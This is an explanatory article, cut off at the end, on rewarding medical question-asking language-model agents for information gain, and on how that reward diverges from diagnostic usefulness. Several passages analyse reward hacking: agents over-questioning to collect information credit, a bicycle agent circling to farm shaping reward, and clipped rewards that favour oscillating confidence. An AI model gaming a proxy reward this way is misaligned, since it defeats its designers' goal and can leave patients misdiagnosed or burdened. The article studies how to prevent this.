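# Information-gain rewards for question-asking agents and their divergence from diagnostic usefulness

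## What is a question-asking agent rewarded for?

A question-asking agent is a program that chooses questions, reads the answers, and then commits to a diagnosis or another action. Most are now large language models. Medicine is an obvious use for them because patients rarely describe their case completely. Someone who reports chest pain may not mention when it started, which medicines they take, or whether the pain spreads to the arm, and a diagnosis based only on the first complaint could be badly wrong. Language models score well on medical exam questions, but these hide the difficulty because they already include the relevant findings.

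Developers train these agents by scoring their attempts and adjusting the model towards those that scored well. The simplest approach is to score the final diagnosis. Some developers now add a smaller reward for each question, based on how much information the answer provides. But a question can provide information without helping the patient, and an agent rewarded for each question may learn to ask questions like that.

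### One interview, step by step

*PCQC* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) models the medical interview as a loop. A case file holds all the facts about the patient, which stay fixed, but the agent sees only the opening information and the questions and answers so far. At each turn, the agent either asks a question or commits, meaning it stops asking and gives its final diagnosis. If it asks, a simulated patient (here a second language model) answers from the case file, and the exchange is added to the record. The agent has at most ten turns, including the final diagnosis.

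*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) uses a simpler version of the loop, designed so that everything can be calculated. In its task on acute chest and abdominal complaints, the simulator hides how severe the illness is. The agent can ask about 18 yes-or-no findings, one at a time, and must choose one of five actions within 12 turns. A table gives the value of each action at each level of severity, and each question subtracts 0.03 from the agent's score. An agent that asks three questions and then takes an action worth 0.90 scores 0.90 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.81. A fourth question is worth asking only if it is expected to raise the action's value by more than 0.03. That expected increase, before subtracting the 0.03, is the question's decision value.

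Each answer should also change the belief, meaning the probabilities that the agent, or a model of the case, assigns to the possible conditions given the answers so far. Murphy and Saenz can compute the belief exactly because they chose the simulator's probabilities. A language model keeps no explicit record of these probabilities, so researchers have to estimate its belief.

### Entropy and information gain

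Entropy measures how uncertain a belief is. For conditions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

with the result in bits. (Natural logarithms give nats instead; one bit is about 0.69 nats.) A belief that splits evenly between two diseases has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two possibilities allow. A belief that puts everything on one disease has an entropy of 0.

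Suppose a patient has either disease A or disease B, at 50/50, and that fever occurs in 80% of people with A and 20% of people with B. The agent asks about fever. Among 100 such patients, 50 have A, and 40 of them have a fever; 50 have B, and 10 of them have a fever. So 50 patients answer yes, 40 of those have A, and a yes therefore moves the belief to 80/20 in favour of A. By the same count, a no moves it to 80/20 in favour of B. Either way the entropy is now

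−(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.722 bits

Information gain is the fall in entropy that an answer brings, so the gain here is 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits.

The two answers bring the same gain only because the example is symmetrical. If the agent instead starts with a 90/10 belief in favour of B and the patient reports a fever, confidence in B drops to about 69%, entropy rises from 0.469 to 0.890 bits, and the gain is about −0.42 bits. If the patient answers no, confidence in B rises to 97% and entropy falls to 0.179 bits. Because the agent cannot know which answer is coming, *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) scores a question by its expected information gain, which is the average gain over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. Here that is 0.26 × (−0.42) + 0.74 × 0.29, or about 0.10 bits.

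Expected gain is never negative, and it is zero only when the answer is independent of the condition. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) explain in *Optimal experimental design* that entropy falls on average, though not for every answer. This difference matters because some designers reward the expected gain of the question, while others reward the gain from the answer actually received. A doctor would want to know about a fever that casts doubt on a confident diagnosis, but an agent rewarded for the actual fall in entropy loses 0.42 bits for discovering it.

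The measure is much older than language models. In 1956 the statistician Lindley used Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication to score experiments by how much they could be expected to teach. He said the measure was for settings where the aim is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Huan and colleagues credit Bernardo with a decision-theoretic justification in 1979, which treated reporting a probability distribution as the decision, whereas a clinician has to decide on a treatment.

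The other origin of this reward is the parlour game twenty questions. A yes-or-no question that splits the remaining candidates in half gains one bit of information, and twenty such questions can identify one object among 2²⁰, or a little over a million. The fever question gains much less than one bit because fever occurs in both diseases. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, train a language model on this game with expected information gain as part of its reward, treating each question as an experiment in Lindley's sense. Information gain suits the game very well because the only aim is to identify the object, and no wrong guess is more dangerous than another. In a clinic, mistaking a heart attack for heartburn is far worse than the reverse, but entropy doesn't account for this difference because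 it depends only on probabilities.

### Learning from a score at the end

In reinforcement learning, the agent makes an attempt, a program computes the reward, and an update to the model makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent's policy is its way of choosing its next step, and training aims for the policy that earns the most reward on average. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that rewards for language models are typically sparse, meaning that the model gets no reward at intermediate steps and a single score when it has finished.

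A bare score is hard to learn from, since 0.81 might be excellent on a difficult case and poor on an easy one. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, deals with this by having the agent attempt the same case several times and comparing the attempts with one another. An older method, PPO, trains an additional model to predict how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO does without it, which saves memory, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, give the comparison as

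advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Murphy and Saenz use groups of eight interviews. If two end in the right diagnosis and score 1, and the other six score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight interviews fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the case.

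None of this requires anyone to judge the intermediate steps, and the approach can work well. Guo and colleagues trained a model with rules that checked only its final answers and their format, and its accuracy on a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But a mathematics problem states all the facts needed to solve it, and the model had nobody to question.

### Which of the eight questions helped?

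Suppose one of the two successful interviews from the group above contained eight questions. The third, about pain spreading to the arm, settled the diagnosis. The fifth repeated the second in other words, and the last three were about a holiday. Standard GRPO gives all eight the same advantage of +1.73, so the update strengthens the holiday questions as much as the decisive one. Working out which steps deserve credit for a result is called the credit assignment problem. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of proposed solutions, describes the opposite case, in which a single wrong step at turn 3 receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct steps after it. *ProMed* (2025), which trains a medical agent with GRPO, identifies the same problem in interviews that mix revealing questions with redundant ones.

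The outcome reward does contain some information about individual questions. Over enough interviews, good questions will appear more often in successes than in failures, so the averages will slowly favour them. But this signal is noisy. Where questions are penalised, dropping one always avoids the penalty, whereas asking a good one helps only if the agent also uses the answer well. Murphy and Saenz warn that, for this reason, outcome-only training can push an agent towards asking fewer questions.

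So designers add an information reward, an extra payment for each question according to what it brings in. Murphy and Saenz train with

training reward = worth of the action − 0.03 × number of questions + λ × total fall in entropy

where λ (lambda) is a number that the designer picks. A repeated question leaves the belief where it was and earns nothing. Even when all eight interviews end in the wrong action, the ones that found out more can now score higher than the ones that found out less, and training has something to work with. The choice of λ is delicate. Take the fever question, at 0.278 bits. With λ at 0.2 it earns 0.056, which more than covers its cost of 0.03, so asking it pays whether or not the answer has any bearing on what the agent does next. Below a λ of about 0.11 it no longer pays for itself and has to earn its keep through a better action.

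Reward shaping adds rewards during an episode to make a goal easier to learn. One variety, potential-based shaping, leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions. Murphy and Saenz were inspired by it but do not claim that their reward has this guarantee.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that an agent needs both kinds of reward because it needs two skills, asking good questions and recognising when it knows enough. Expected information gain provides feedback at every turn but doesn't measure whether the search succeeds. The outcome reward does measure this, but gives no feedback along the way. Their training partly supported this argument. The model rarely made a specific guess early on, so they began with the outcome reward alone and added the information reward later.

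Current medical agents may ask fewer than eight questions per case. In Li and colleagues' tests, an agent that learned only from final diagnoses asked 2.25 on average, so there was less credit to divide among questions than in a long interview. Even so, scoring individual questions as well raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 58.7% to 63.1%, and the agent asked a third fewer questions. The score was the probability that a separate model assigned to the correct diagnosis after each answer. This is closely related to information gain but doesn't measure a fall in entropy, so the result supports question-level credit in general more than it supports entropy in particular.

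### The goal, the outcome reward and the information reward

The clinical goal is diagnostic usefulness, which means asking questions that lead to a correct and safe decision at a reasonable burden to the patient. No training program computes this, but a program can compute an outcome reward for the final diagnosis or action and an information reward for each question. Diagnostic usefulness and the two rewards can all diverge from one another within a single case.

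Suppose two agents question a man whose chest pain comes from a heart attack. The first asks his age and commits to "heart attack". It collects nearly the whole outcome reward and very little information reward, but it was guessing, and the same guess will be wrong for the next patient, who has strained a muscle. The second asks about the pain, the sweating and the result of the heart tracing. Calculated from those answers, a heart attack is almost certain, but the agent commits to heartburn. It earns a high information reward, and the man goes home untreated. This can happen in a set-up like Murphy and Saenz's because the simulator calculates the belief from the findings, while the language model picks the action.

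Both rewards are proxy rewards, measurable quantities that stand in for a goal nobody can score directly. The outcome reward is closer to that goal but still differs from it. Li and colleagues check a choice from a list of answer options, and Murphy and Saenz describe the values in their table as design choices, not estimates of what happens to real patients.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the real goal fails to improve or gets worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. This standard is so strict that only trivial pairs of rewards meet it when all policies are allowed, including those that choose partly at random. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical test, which counts a trained agent as hacking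 if it does worse on the true goal than a baseline such as ordinary human behaviour. An agent can hack a reward without intending to. The agents in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, mostly did the task exactly as the researchers had defined it, but the researchers had meant a different task.

An information reward gives an agent another way to hack its reward. Yang and colleagues observe that every extra shaping term gives a policy something more to exploit, and that a sparse reward is harder to hack because it offers fewer openings. Guo and colleagues kept learned reward models out of their reasoning tasks because they had seen such models get hacked in large-scale training. Their experience is relevant wherever a language model's own probabilities determine a question's reward. As a precaution, Murphy and Saenz leave the information credit out of every evaluation. An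 agent that has only learned to collect the credit gains nothing on their test, and it still loses 0.03 for each question it asks.

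## Does the most informative question lead to the best decision?

The most informative question does not always lead to the best decision. An answer improves a decision only if it changes what the agent does, and an answer can remove a great deal of uncertainty without doing so. In a 1961 textbook, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer showed how to value a question by its effect on the decision. Ronald Howard developed the idea in 1966 under the name "value of information". He argued that a measure built only from probabilities cannot show how much an uncertainty matters to someone who has to act on it.

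### Two formulas with the same shape

Suppose the agent has a table with the cost of each action under each condition. For any belief, it can work out the average cost of every action and choose the cheapest. Call that lowest average cost L:

L(belief) = minimum over actions of Σ P(condition) × cost(action, condition)

The decision value of a question is the average fall in L once the agent has the answer:

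decision value = L(belief now) − Σ P(answer) × L(belief after that answer)

Expected information gain has the same form, with entropy H in place of L:

expected information gain = H(belief now) − Σ P(answer) × H(belief after that answer)

Like expected information gain, decision value is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done without it. But decision value is zero whenever the same action is best after every possible answer, even if the answer provides a lot of information about the condition.

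### A question that gains one bit and changes nothing

A patient has one of three conditions. A and B each have probability 0.49, and C has probability 0.02. (A could be a strained muscle, B heartburn and C a heart attack.) Patients with A or B should go home, while patients with C need emergency care. The costs are as follows.

| Action | A (49%) | B (49%) | C (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 0 | 100 |
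| Treat as an emergency | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With no further information, the expected loss is 0.02 × 100 = 2 for sending the patient home and 0.98 × 5 = 4.9 for emergency treatment. The agent should send the patient home, so L is 2. The entropy of the belief is 1.12 bits.

Question 1 separates B from A and C, and the patient always answers it correctly. In 49% of cases the answer is B, and the patient goes home at no cost. In the other 51%, the probability of C rises to 0.02 / 0.51, or 3.9%. Sending this patient home costs 3.92 on average and emergency treatment costs 4.80, so the patient still goes home. The average cost over both answers is 0.51 × 3.92 = 2, the same as before the question. Question 1 therefore has a decision value of 0, even though it reduces the entropy to 0.12 bits, an information gain of 1.00 bit.

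Question 2 identifies C. The answer is yes in 2% of cases, and those patients get emergency treatment. The other 98% go home. The agent makes no harmful mistakes, so L falls from 2 to 0 and the decision value is 2. But the agent still can't tell A from B, so 0.98 bits of entropy remain and the information gain is only 0.14 bits.

An agent that chose its question by information gain would therefore ask Question 1 and still send patients with heart attacks home. Nearly all of the entropy comes from uncertainty between A and B, which makes no difference to the treatment. Because entropy depends only on probabilities, neither information gain would change if C were a bruised rib instead of a heart attack.

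Decision value, by contrast, depends on the costs. With the costs above, emergency treatment is the better choice once the probability of C exceeds 5/105, or 4.8%, and no answer to Question 1 raises it that far. If missing C cost 150 instead of 100, the threshold would drop to 3.2%. The agent would then treat everyone without B as an emergency, and the decision value would be 0.55 for Question 1 and 3 for Question 2.

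Measuring uncertainty about something closer to the decision partly fixes this problem. If the agent tracks only whether the patient has an emergency, Question 2 still yields 0.14 bits, but Question 1 yields only 0.02. Question 1 would still earn that small credit even though its answer doesn't change the decision. Murphy and Saenz found that credit for reducing uncertainty improved decisions in a diagnostic task of this kind, where the hidden variable was the severity of the illness and not its name.

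### Would another measure choose better?

Psychologists who study how people choose questions have proposed several alternatives to information gain. Probability gain is the average rise in the chance of naming the right condition. Impact is the average total change in the conditions' probabilities, whether up or down. A simpler rule scores a question by its chance of leaving only one possible condition. All three measures favour Question 1.

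| Measure | Question 1 (is it B?) | Question 2 (is it C?) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 1.00 bit | 0.14 bits |
| Probability gain | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Impact | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Chance of certainty | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Decision value | 0 | 2 |

An outcome reward for correct diagnoses encourages probability gain, which equals the decision value for a table that assigns a loss of 1 to every wrong diagnosis and 0 to every right one. An agent with this reward and a single question should ask Question 1, which raises its accuracy from 49% to 98%, whereas Question 2 raises it only to 51%. So replacing the information reward with an outcome reward doesn't solve the problem unless the outcome reward includes the harms.

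Different definitions of entropy can also rank the same pair of tests in opposite orders. Crupi, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Information Theory Meets Human Cognition*, used computer searches to find such cases. One resembles the example above, with three conditions whose probabilities are 0.500, 0.499 and 0.001. The first test almost settles which of the two common conditions is present. The second nearly always rules out the rare one and does little else. Shannon entropy, the standard measure, scores the first test much higher. A measure that counts only how many conditions remain possible ranks the second higher, because the first never eliminates any condition with certainty.

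Counting eliminated conditions does not specifically protect rare emergencies, because the count would be the same if the rare condition were harmless. It also fails in the A/B/C example, where it favors Question 1, which eliminates 1.49 conditions on average, over Question 2, which eliminates 1.02.

### The case for information gain

There is one decision for which information gain is exactly the right measure. Suppose that the agent's final act is to report a probability for each condition, and that a logarithmic rule scores the report. If the agent gave probability r to the condition that turns out to be true, it pays −log₂ r. Its average cost is then

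−Σ P(condition) × log₂ r(condition)

The expected cost is lowest when the agent reports its real belief (r = P), and that lowest cost is the entropy of the belief. So L equals H, and the formula for decision value becomes the formula for information gain. Bernardo's 1979 justification of information gain relies on this kind of decision.

In the example, an agent that reports 49%, 49% and 2% for A, B and C is penalised about 1.03 bits if the patient has A or B and 5.64 bits if the patient has C. So the logarithmic rule penalises an agent for giving a low probability to something that turns out to be true. But the size of the penalty depends on the probability the agent gave the condition, not on how dangerous the condition is.

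A more practical argument for information gain is that it needs no table of harms. Murphy and Saenz could write one because their agent had only five actions and a few levels of severity. A general medical agent might face thousands of conditions, and doctors would disagree about many of the entries. Avoiding the table is an advantage, but a designer who rewards information gain still makes a value judgement, because they have in effect chosen logarithmic loss as the measure of harm, whether or not it is defensible for a patient with chest pain.

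Information gain is also sensible when nobody knows yet what the decision will be. Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, distinguishes "disinterested" measures, which suit gathering information with no immediate action in mind, from measures tied to a specific situation, which suit cases where making the best decision matters more than having the right belief. An agent that takes a patient's history for a doctor to read later falls between these cases. Whether the patient has a strained muscle or heartburn doesn't affect today's decision to send them home, but it could matter if they come back next month.

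Finally, choosing questions by decision value can be short-sighted if the agent calculates it one question at a time. In a guessing game with 16 equally likely candidates and a point for the right guess, a question that splits the candidates 8 to 8 raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/16 to 2/16. Asking about a single candidate raises it by the same amount, as does any other yes-or-no question that splits the candidates. Crupi and colleagues note that this result is general, so a player who maximises probability gain, the expected increase in the chance of a correct guess, has no reason to split the candidates evenly. Information gain is highest for the even split, and four such splits identify the answer.

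The same thing can happen in the clinic. In the A/B/C example, another symptom might occur in 80% of people with C and 40% of people with A or B. On its own, this symptom raises the probability of C from 2% to only 3.9%, so the patient still goes home and asking about it has a decision value of 0, as does Question 1. But a patient who has the symptom and doesn't have B has a 7.5% chance of C, which is high enough to justify emergency treatment. Asking both questions lowers the average loss from 2 to 1.38. An agent that scored each question separately by its decision value would have no reason to ask either.

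An agent could avoid this by planning whole sequences of questions, but the calculation grows quickly. With 18 yes-or-no findings, each present, absent or not yet asked about, there are 3¹⁸ possible records, or about 387 million. Information gain takes much less computation and is a reasonable rough guide to which questions may become useful later.

Designers can end up rewarding information gain even when they start by considering how answers affect decisions. Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026) write in *ECHO* that a question's value depends partly on whether the answer would change future action. But in their main game, where the agent has to find a secret number, the largest part of the reward is the fraction of remaining candidates that each answer eliminates. That suits the game, but in a clinic the same formula would count a heart attack the same as any other possible diagnosis.

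### When one source is better for every decision

The value of a question depends on the decision, but one question can still be at least as good as another for every decision, whatever the starting belief and however harmful each mistake would be. The statistician David Blackwell showed in the early 1950s that this is true if and only if the second question's answers are a garbled version of the first's. "Garbled" means that someone who had only the first question's answers could imitate the second's by adding random noise, without knowing the patient's condition.

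Suppose a patient knows whether the pain spread to their arm, and a relative passes on the patient's answer but gets it wrong one time in five. Anyone with the patient's answer could produce equally unreliable reports by randomly reversing it one time in five. Asking the patient is therefore at least as good as asking the relative for any decision.

Neither Question 1 nor Question 2 is a noisier version of the other. Adding noise to a "not B" answer to Question 1 can't reveal whether the patient has A or C, and adding noise to a "not C" answer to Question 2 can't reveal whether the patient has A or B. Blackwell's result therefore guarantees that each question is better than the other for some decision. Question 1 would be better if patients with heartburn needed a drug that was bad for everyone else and the heart attack were a minor complaint. A question that revealed the exact condition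 would be at least as good as either one for every decision.

If one source is better than another in Blackwell's sense, it also has at least as much expected information gain, because reporting a probability under the logarithmic rule is one of the decisions his result covers. The reverse doesn't follow. Information gain can rank any two questions, including the many pairs that Blackwell's ordering leaves unranked. This makes it convenient for training, which requires a numerical reward, but a higher number guarantees a better expected result only when the decision is to report a probability under the logarithmic rule.

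The more informative test can lead to more wrong diagnoses even when there is no rare emergency and all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose that a patient has one of two equally likely conditions. One test identifies the condition with certainty 70% of the time and is inconclusive the other 30%. Its expected information gain is 0.70 bits, and an agent that guesses after an inconclusive result will be right 85% of the time. A second test always gives a result, which is wrong 10% of the time. Its expected information gain is only 0.53 bits, but an agent that follows it will be right 90% of the time.

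### Which questions do people choose?

Experiments on whether people choose questions by information gain give mixed results, which depend heavily on how people learn the probabilities. If people reliably chose this way, that would be some evidence that information gain captures what they ordinarily mean by a useful question.

Nelson told students how common each feature was in each species of imaginary alien, then asked them to rank four questions by how well they would identify an alien's species. Of the 148 usable rankings, 32% exactly matched the ranking given by information gain. Another 27% matched the ranking given by both probability gain and impact, which agreed in this task. None matched diagnosticity, an older measure that uses the ratio of an answer's probabilities under the two hypotheses.

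Diagnosticity has a serious flaw, because it gives infinite value to any question with a possible answer that would rule out a hypothesis, however unlikely that answer is. Nelson showed this with about 500 passers-by on a university campus. Asking about hair length would let someone identify a passer-by's gender correctly 93% of the time. Asking about a beard would achieve only 59%, but that question has infinite diagnosticity because none of the women had a beard.

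A later experiment separated information gain from probability gain. In *Experience matters*, Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010) had students classify pictures of plankton into two species, with feedback after each attempt, until they had mastered the probabilities. This typically took about 700 to 1,100 attempts. The students then chose one of two features to look at before classifying each specimen.

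In one version, the first feature had an information gain of 0.135 bits and the second had 0.280. But the second feature never changed the best guess, just as Question 1 never changed the treatment, while the first raised the chance of guessing correctly by about 7 percentage points. Most students (82%) chose the first feature despite its lower information gain. Across the four versions, between 82% and 97% preferred the feature with the higher probability gain.

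When the researchers instead described the probabilities in words and numbers, the preference disappeared or reversed. In the version above, only 27% chose the feature that improved their guesses. A student's choice in one format did not predict their choice in the other, even though the probabilities were identical. This suggests that people are better at finding the questions that matter for a decision when they have practised making that decision.

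In medical scenarios, people can also value information they cannot use. In 1988, Baron, Beattie and Hershey described a patient who had one of three diseases, with probabilities of 64%, 24% and 12%. One available test would leave the first disease the most likely whatever the result. Participants rated its usefulness at 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for a completely irrelevant test. Baron and his co-authors called this "information bias". Nelson points out that the bias largely disappears if information gain or impact is the standard, and Crupi and colleagues consider the higher rating at least reasonable. That would be a good defence if more tests could follow, but the participants could order only one test before treating the patient, so its result could not have improved their choice of diagnosis.

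Crupi and colleagues also looked for a single measure that would explain the different experiments. They used a family of entropies with two adjustable settings, which control how heavily the measure discounts unlikely hypotheses and how much weight it gives to near-certainty. The measures that best fitted people's choices in the plankton task discount unlikely hypotheses heavily, which would be worrying in a clinic where the emergency has a probability of 2%. But all mistakes counted equally in the plankton task, so we can't tell from it what people would do if one mistake were much worse than another. Nelson and colleagues say that in such cases people should choose questions according to how bad each mistake would be, rather than by a general-purpose measure of information.

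## Can an information reward be added without changing the goal?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. To help it learn, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it collected the reward for the stretch that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

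An agent that earns a reward for each question could keep gathering information without getting any closer to a good decision. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to reward progress without changing which policy is best. An information reward can take this form, but only if the designer also rewards the agent for whatever uncertainty remains when it commits to a decision.

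### Why the extra payments cancel

Ng and colleagues start by giving every state a score, which they call its potential and write as Φ (phi). A state is the situation the agent is in. For the bicycle this includes its position, and for a question-asking agent it is the record of questions and answers so far. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ (gamma) is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, so F is simply the change in potential.

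The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate the idea with a short row of states. The agent has to move right to reach a goal with a reward of 100, and each step before that has a reward of −1. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step to the right and nothing for a step to the left, the agent can step right and back again for a net reward of 3 − 2 = 1, as often as it likes. If the designer instead gives the states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step to the right still adds 3 but a step to the left subtracts 3. The round trip then has a net reward of −2, as it did before any shaping.

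The same thing happens over a whole episode. With γ = 1 and three steps, the extra rewards add up to

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For an episode of N steps and any discount factor, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the total as

shaped total = original total + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

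The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because s₀ is its starting state. If the potential at the end is 0, shaping changes the total reward by the same amount however the agent handles a given case, so the best way of handling it remains the best. Partway through an episode, shaping likewise lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by Φ(s), so the best action stays the same. Klassen points out that the argument covers every policy, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. This is useful because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

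Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of extra reward offers this guarantee unless the designer knows more about the task. Shaping of this kind can change how fast the agent learns without changing its goal. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that, for several algorithms that keep an estimate of each action's value, shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding that potential to the initial estimates.

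### Paying for the uncertainty that remains

For a question-asking agent, an obvious choice of potential is minus the entropy of the belief, Φ = −H, so that a more certain belief has a higher potential. With γ = 1, a question that takes the entropy from H to H′ earns

F = −H′ − (−H) = H − H′

which is the information gain. Over the whole interview, the agent's questions earn the starting entropy minus the final entropy.

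*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, by Eck, Soh and colleagues, had already used potentials that depend on beliefs in 2013, for agents that plan only a few steps ahead. The test agent crossed a grid of rocks, gaining 10 points for sampling a good rock or for leaving, and losing 10 for sampling a bad one. Without shaping, it tended to take the certain 10 points for leaving before examining all the rocks, much like a doctor who commits to a diagnosis too early. The potential that helped most was designed to prevent this by favouring certainty about the rocks before leaving.

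The guarantee also requires the final state to have a potential of 0, a condition that information rewards tend to omit. When the agent commits, it moves from a state with potential −H to a final state with potential 0, so the designer has to add a reward of 0 − (−H) = H for that step, where H is the entropy the agent has left.

Rewarding an agent for its remaining uncertainty only makes up for the information-gain reward it has not earned. In the earlier patient example, the agent considers two diseases equally likely, and a question about fever gains 0.278 bits.

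| What the agent does | Earned by asking | Earned by committing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits at once | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Asks about fever, then commits | 0.278 | 0.722 | 1.000 |

With the final reward adjustment, asking about fever doesn't change the total information reward, so the agent has to judge the question by its effect on the decision. Without that adjustment, the agent receives 0.278 more reward by asking.

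Grześ gives an example in which a shaped agent can prefer the worse of two endings because their potentials differ. From a starting state with potential 0, the agent can reach one ending that is worth 0 and has a potential of 1,000, or another that is worth 100 and has a potential of 10. It prefers the ending worth 0 whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. A medical interview has a huge number of possible endings, because the agent can commit after any set of answers, and the remaining entropy depends on those answers.

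Murphy and Saenz do not claim the guarantee, and they leave out the final reward term. Their agent earns λ × (starting entropy − final entropy) on top of its outcome reward. The starting entropy is the same whatever the agent does, so the added reward in effect penalizes it by λ for each unit of uncertainty left at the end. The agent now has to choose a good action, ask few questions and finish certain. Because of the link between entropy and the logarithmic rule, it is as if the agent were also scored on reporting how likely each level of severity is, with λ as the weight on that score.

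The harm from adding an information reward is limited. Beliefs over three levels of severity have an entropy of at most 1.10 nats, so an agent can earn at most λ × 1.10 for information on average, or 0.22 at λ = 0.2, however many questions it asks. The best policy under the new goal can therefore be at most 0.22 worse on the original one, since otherwise the original best policy would score higher on the combined reward. But a loss of 0.22 is still as large as the penalty for asking seven questions in their set-up.

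Murphy and Saenz use GRPO and give each interview a single score. If they added the final entropy term, the entropy reward would total exactly λ × starting entropy for all eight attempts at a case. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so this constant would cancel and the agent would learn the same thing as it does from the outcome reward alone. With one score per interview, an entropy reward therefore either changes the goal or has no effect. To help the agent learn without changing the goal, a designer would have to give credit to individual questions.

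### When will the agent ask another question?

Without the final payment, it is easy to work out when the agent should ask one more question before committing. If it commits now, it gets the value of the best action under its present belief. If it asks first, it gets the average value of the best action after the answer, minus the cost c, plus λ times the expected information gain. The difference between the two action values is the question's decision value, so the agent asks when

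decision value + λ × expected information gain > c

If the designer also rewarded the entropy remaining when the agent commits, committing now would earn an extra λH. Asking first would earn λ times the information gain plus λ times the entropy left after the answer, and these add up to λH on average. The λ terms would cancel, leaving the original rule of asking only when decision value > c.

Murphy and Saenz used a similar calculation to choose λ for a task on dosing blood thinners. They estimated that a useful question reduces entropy by about 0.33 nats, and the penalty for each question is 0.03. A question that provided this much information but had no decision value would change the agent's score as follows.

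| λ | Information credit | Credit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.010 | −0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | +0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | +0.036 |

The information reward for the question equals the 0.03 penalty for asking it when λ = 0.03/0.33, or about 0.09. At λ = 0.03, the question still needs a decision value of at least 0.02 to be worth asking. At 0.1 the information reward alone slightly exceeds the penalty, and at 0.2 it is more than twice the penalty. The trained agents asked more questions at 0.1 than at 0.03, and more again at 0.2. Because 0.33 nats is 0.48 bits, switching from nats to bits while keeping the same λ would raise every information reward by 44%.

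The A/B/C example from the previous section shows how λ affects which questions the agent asks. Question 1 separated two harmless conditions and gained 1.00 bit with no decision value, while Question 2 identified the heart attack, with a decision value of 2 and a gain of 0.14 bits. If the agent can ask only one question, it wrongly chooses Question 1 when λ × 1.00 > 2 + λ × 0.14, or λ above about 2.3. With a smaller λ and no limit on questions, it still asks Question 2. But once it has ruled out a heart attack, the two harmless conditions are equally likely, so Question 1 still offers a full bit. The agent will ask it whenever λ is greater than c, although the patient will be sent home whatever the answer. This over-questioning starts at a much smaller λ than the one needed to displace Question 2.

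### Rewarding only the rises

The cancellation works only if the agent loses reward when its potential falls. Some information rewards use the probability of the correct diagnosis instead of entropy, with Φ = log p. Suppose that three answers move this probability from 0.1 to 0.2, back to 0.1, and up to 0.2 again. The full reward is

log 2 − log 2 + log 2 = log 2, or 0.69

If the designer sets negative payments to zero, which engineers call clipping, the reward is

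log 2 + 0 + log 2 = 2 log 2, or 1.39

The agent ends up where it was after the first answer, but with twice the reward. As in the bicycle example, it is rewarded for moving closer to the goal but not penalized for moving away. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) clip their belief-change reward in this way in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* because it made training more stable.

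A penalty per question reduces this incentive but may not remove it. With λ = 0.1 and a penalty of 0.03, the two extra questions in the example subtract 0.06 from the reward, but the second rise adds 0.069. Without clipping, the fall and the second rise would cancel, leaving only the penalty. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about bonuses at every step, which can favour longer episodes or delay the ending. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate like this, but it can still change which course of action the agent prefers.

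Clipping negative rewards to zero would remove the 0.42-bit penalty for discovering a fever when the agent began 90% confident in disease B. But it would also raise that agent's average reward for asking about fever from 0.10 to 0.21 bits, although the patient's answers are no more informative than before. An agent trained this way would favour questions whose answers repeatedly raise and lower its confidence.

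### When the belief comes from the model in training

The probabilities in Murphy and Saenz's simulator never change. But when a language model supplies the belief and is itself in training, the same record can have one potential today and another tomorrow. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the guarantee can survive this. The designer must use each state's potential as it stood when the agent visited that state:

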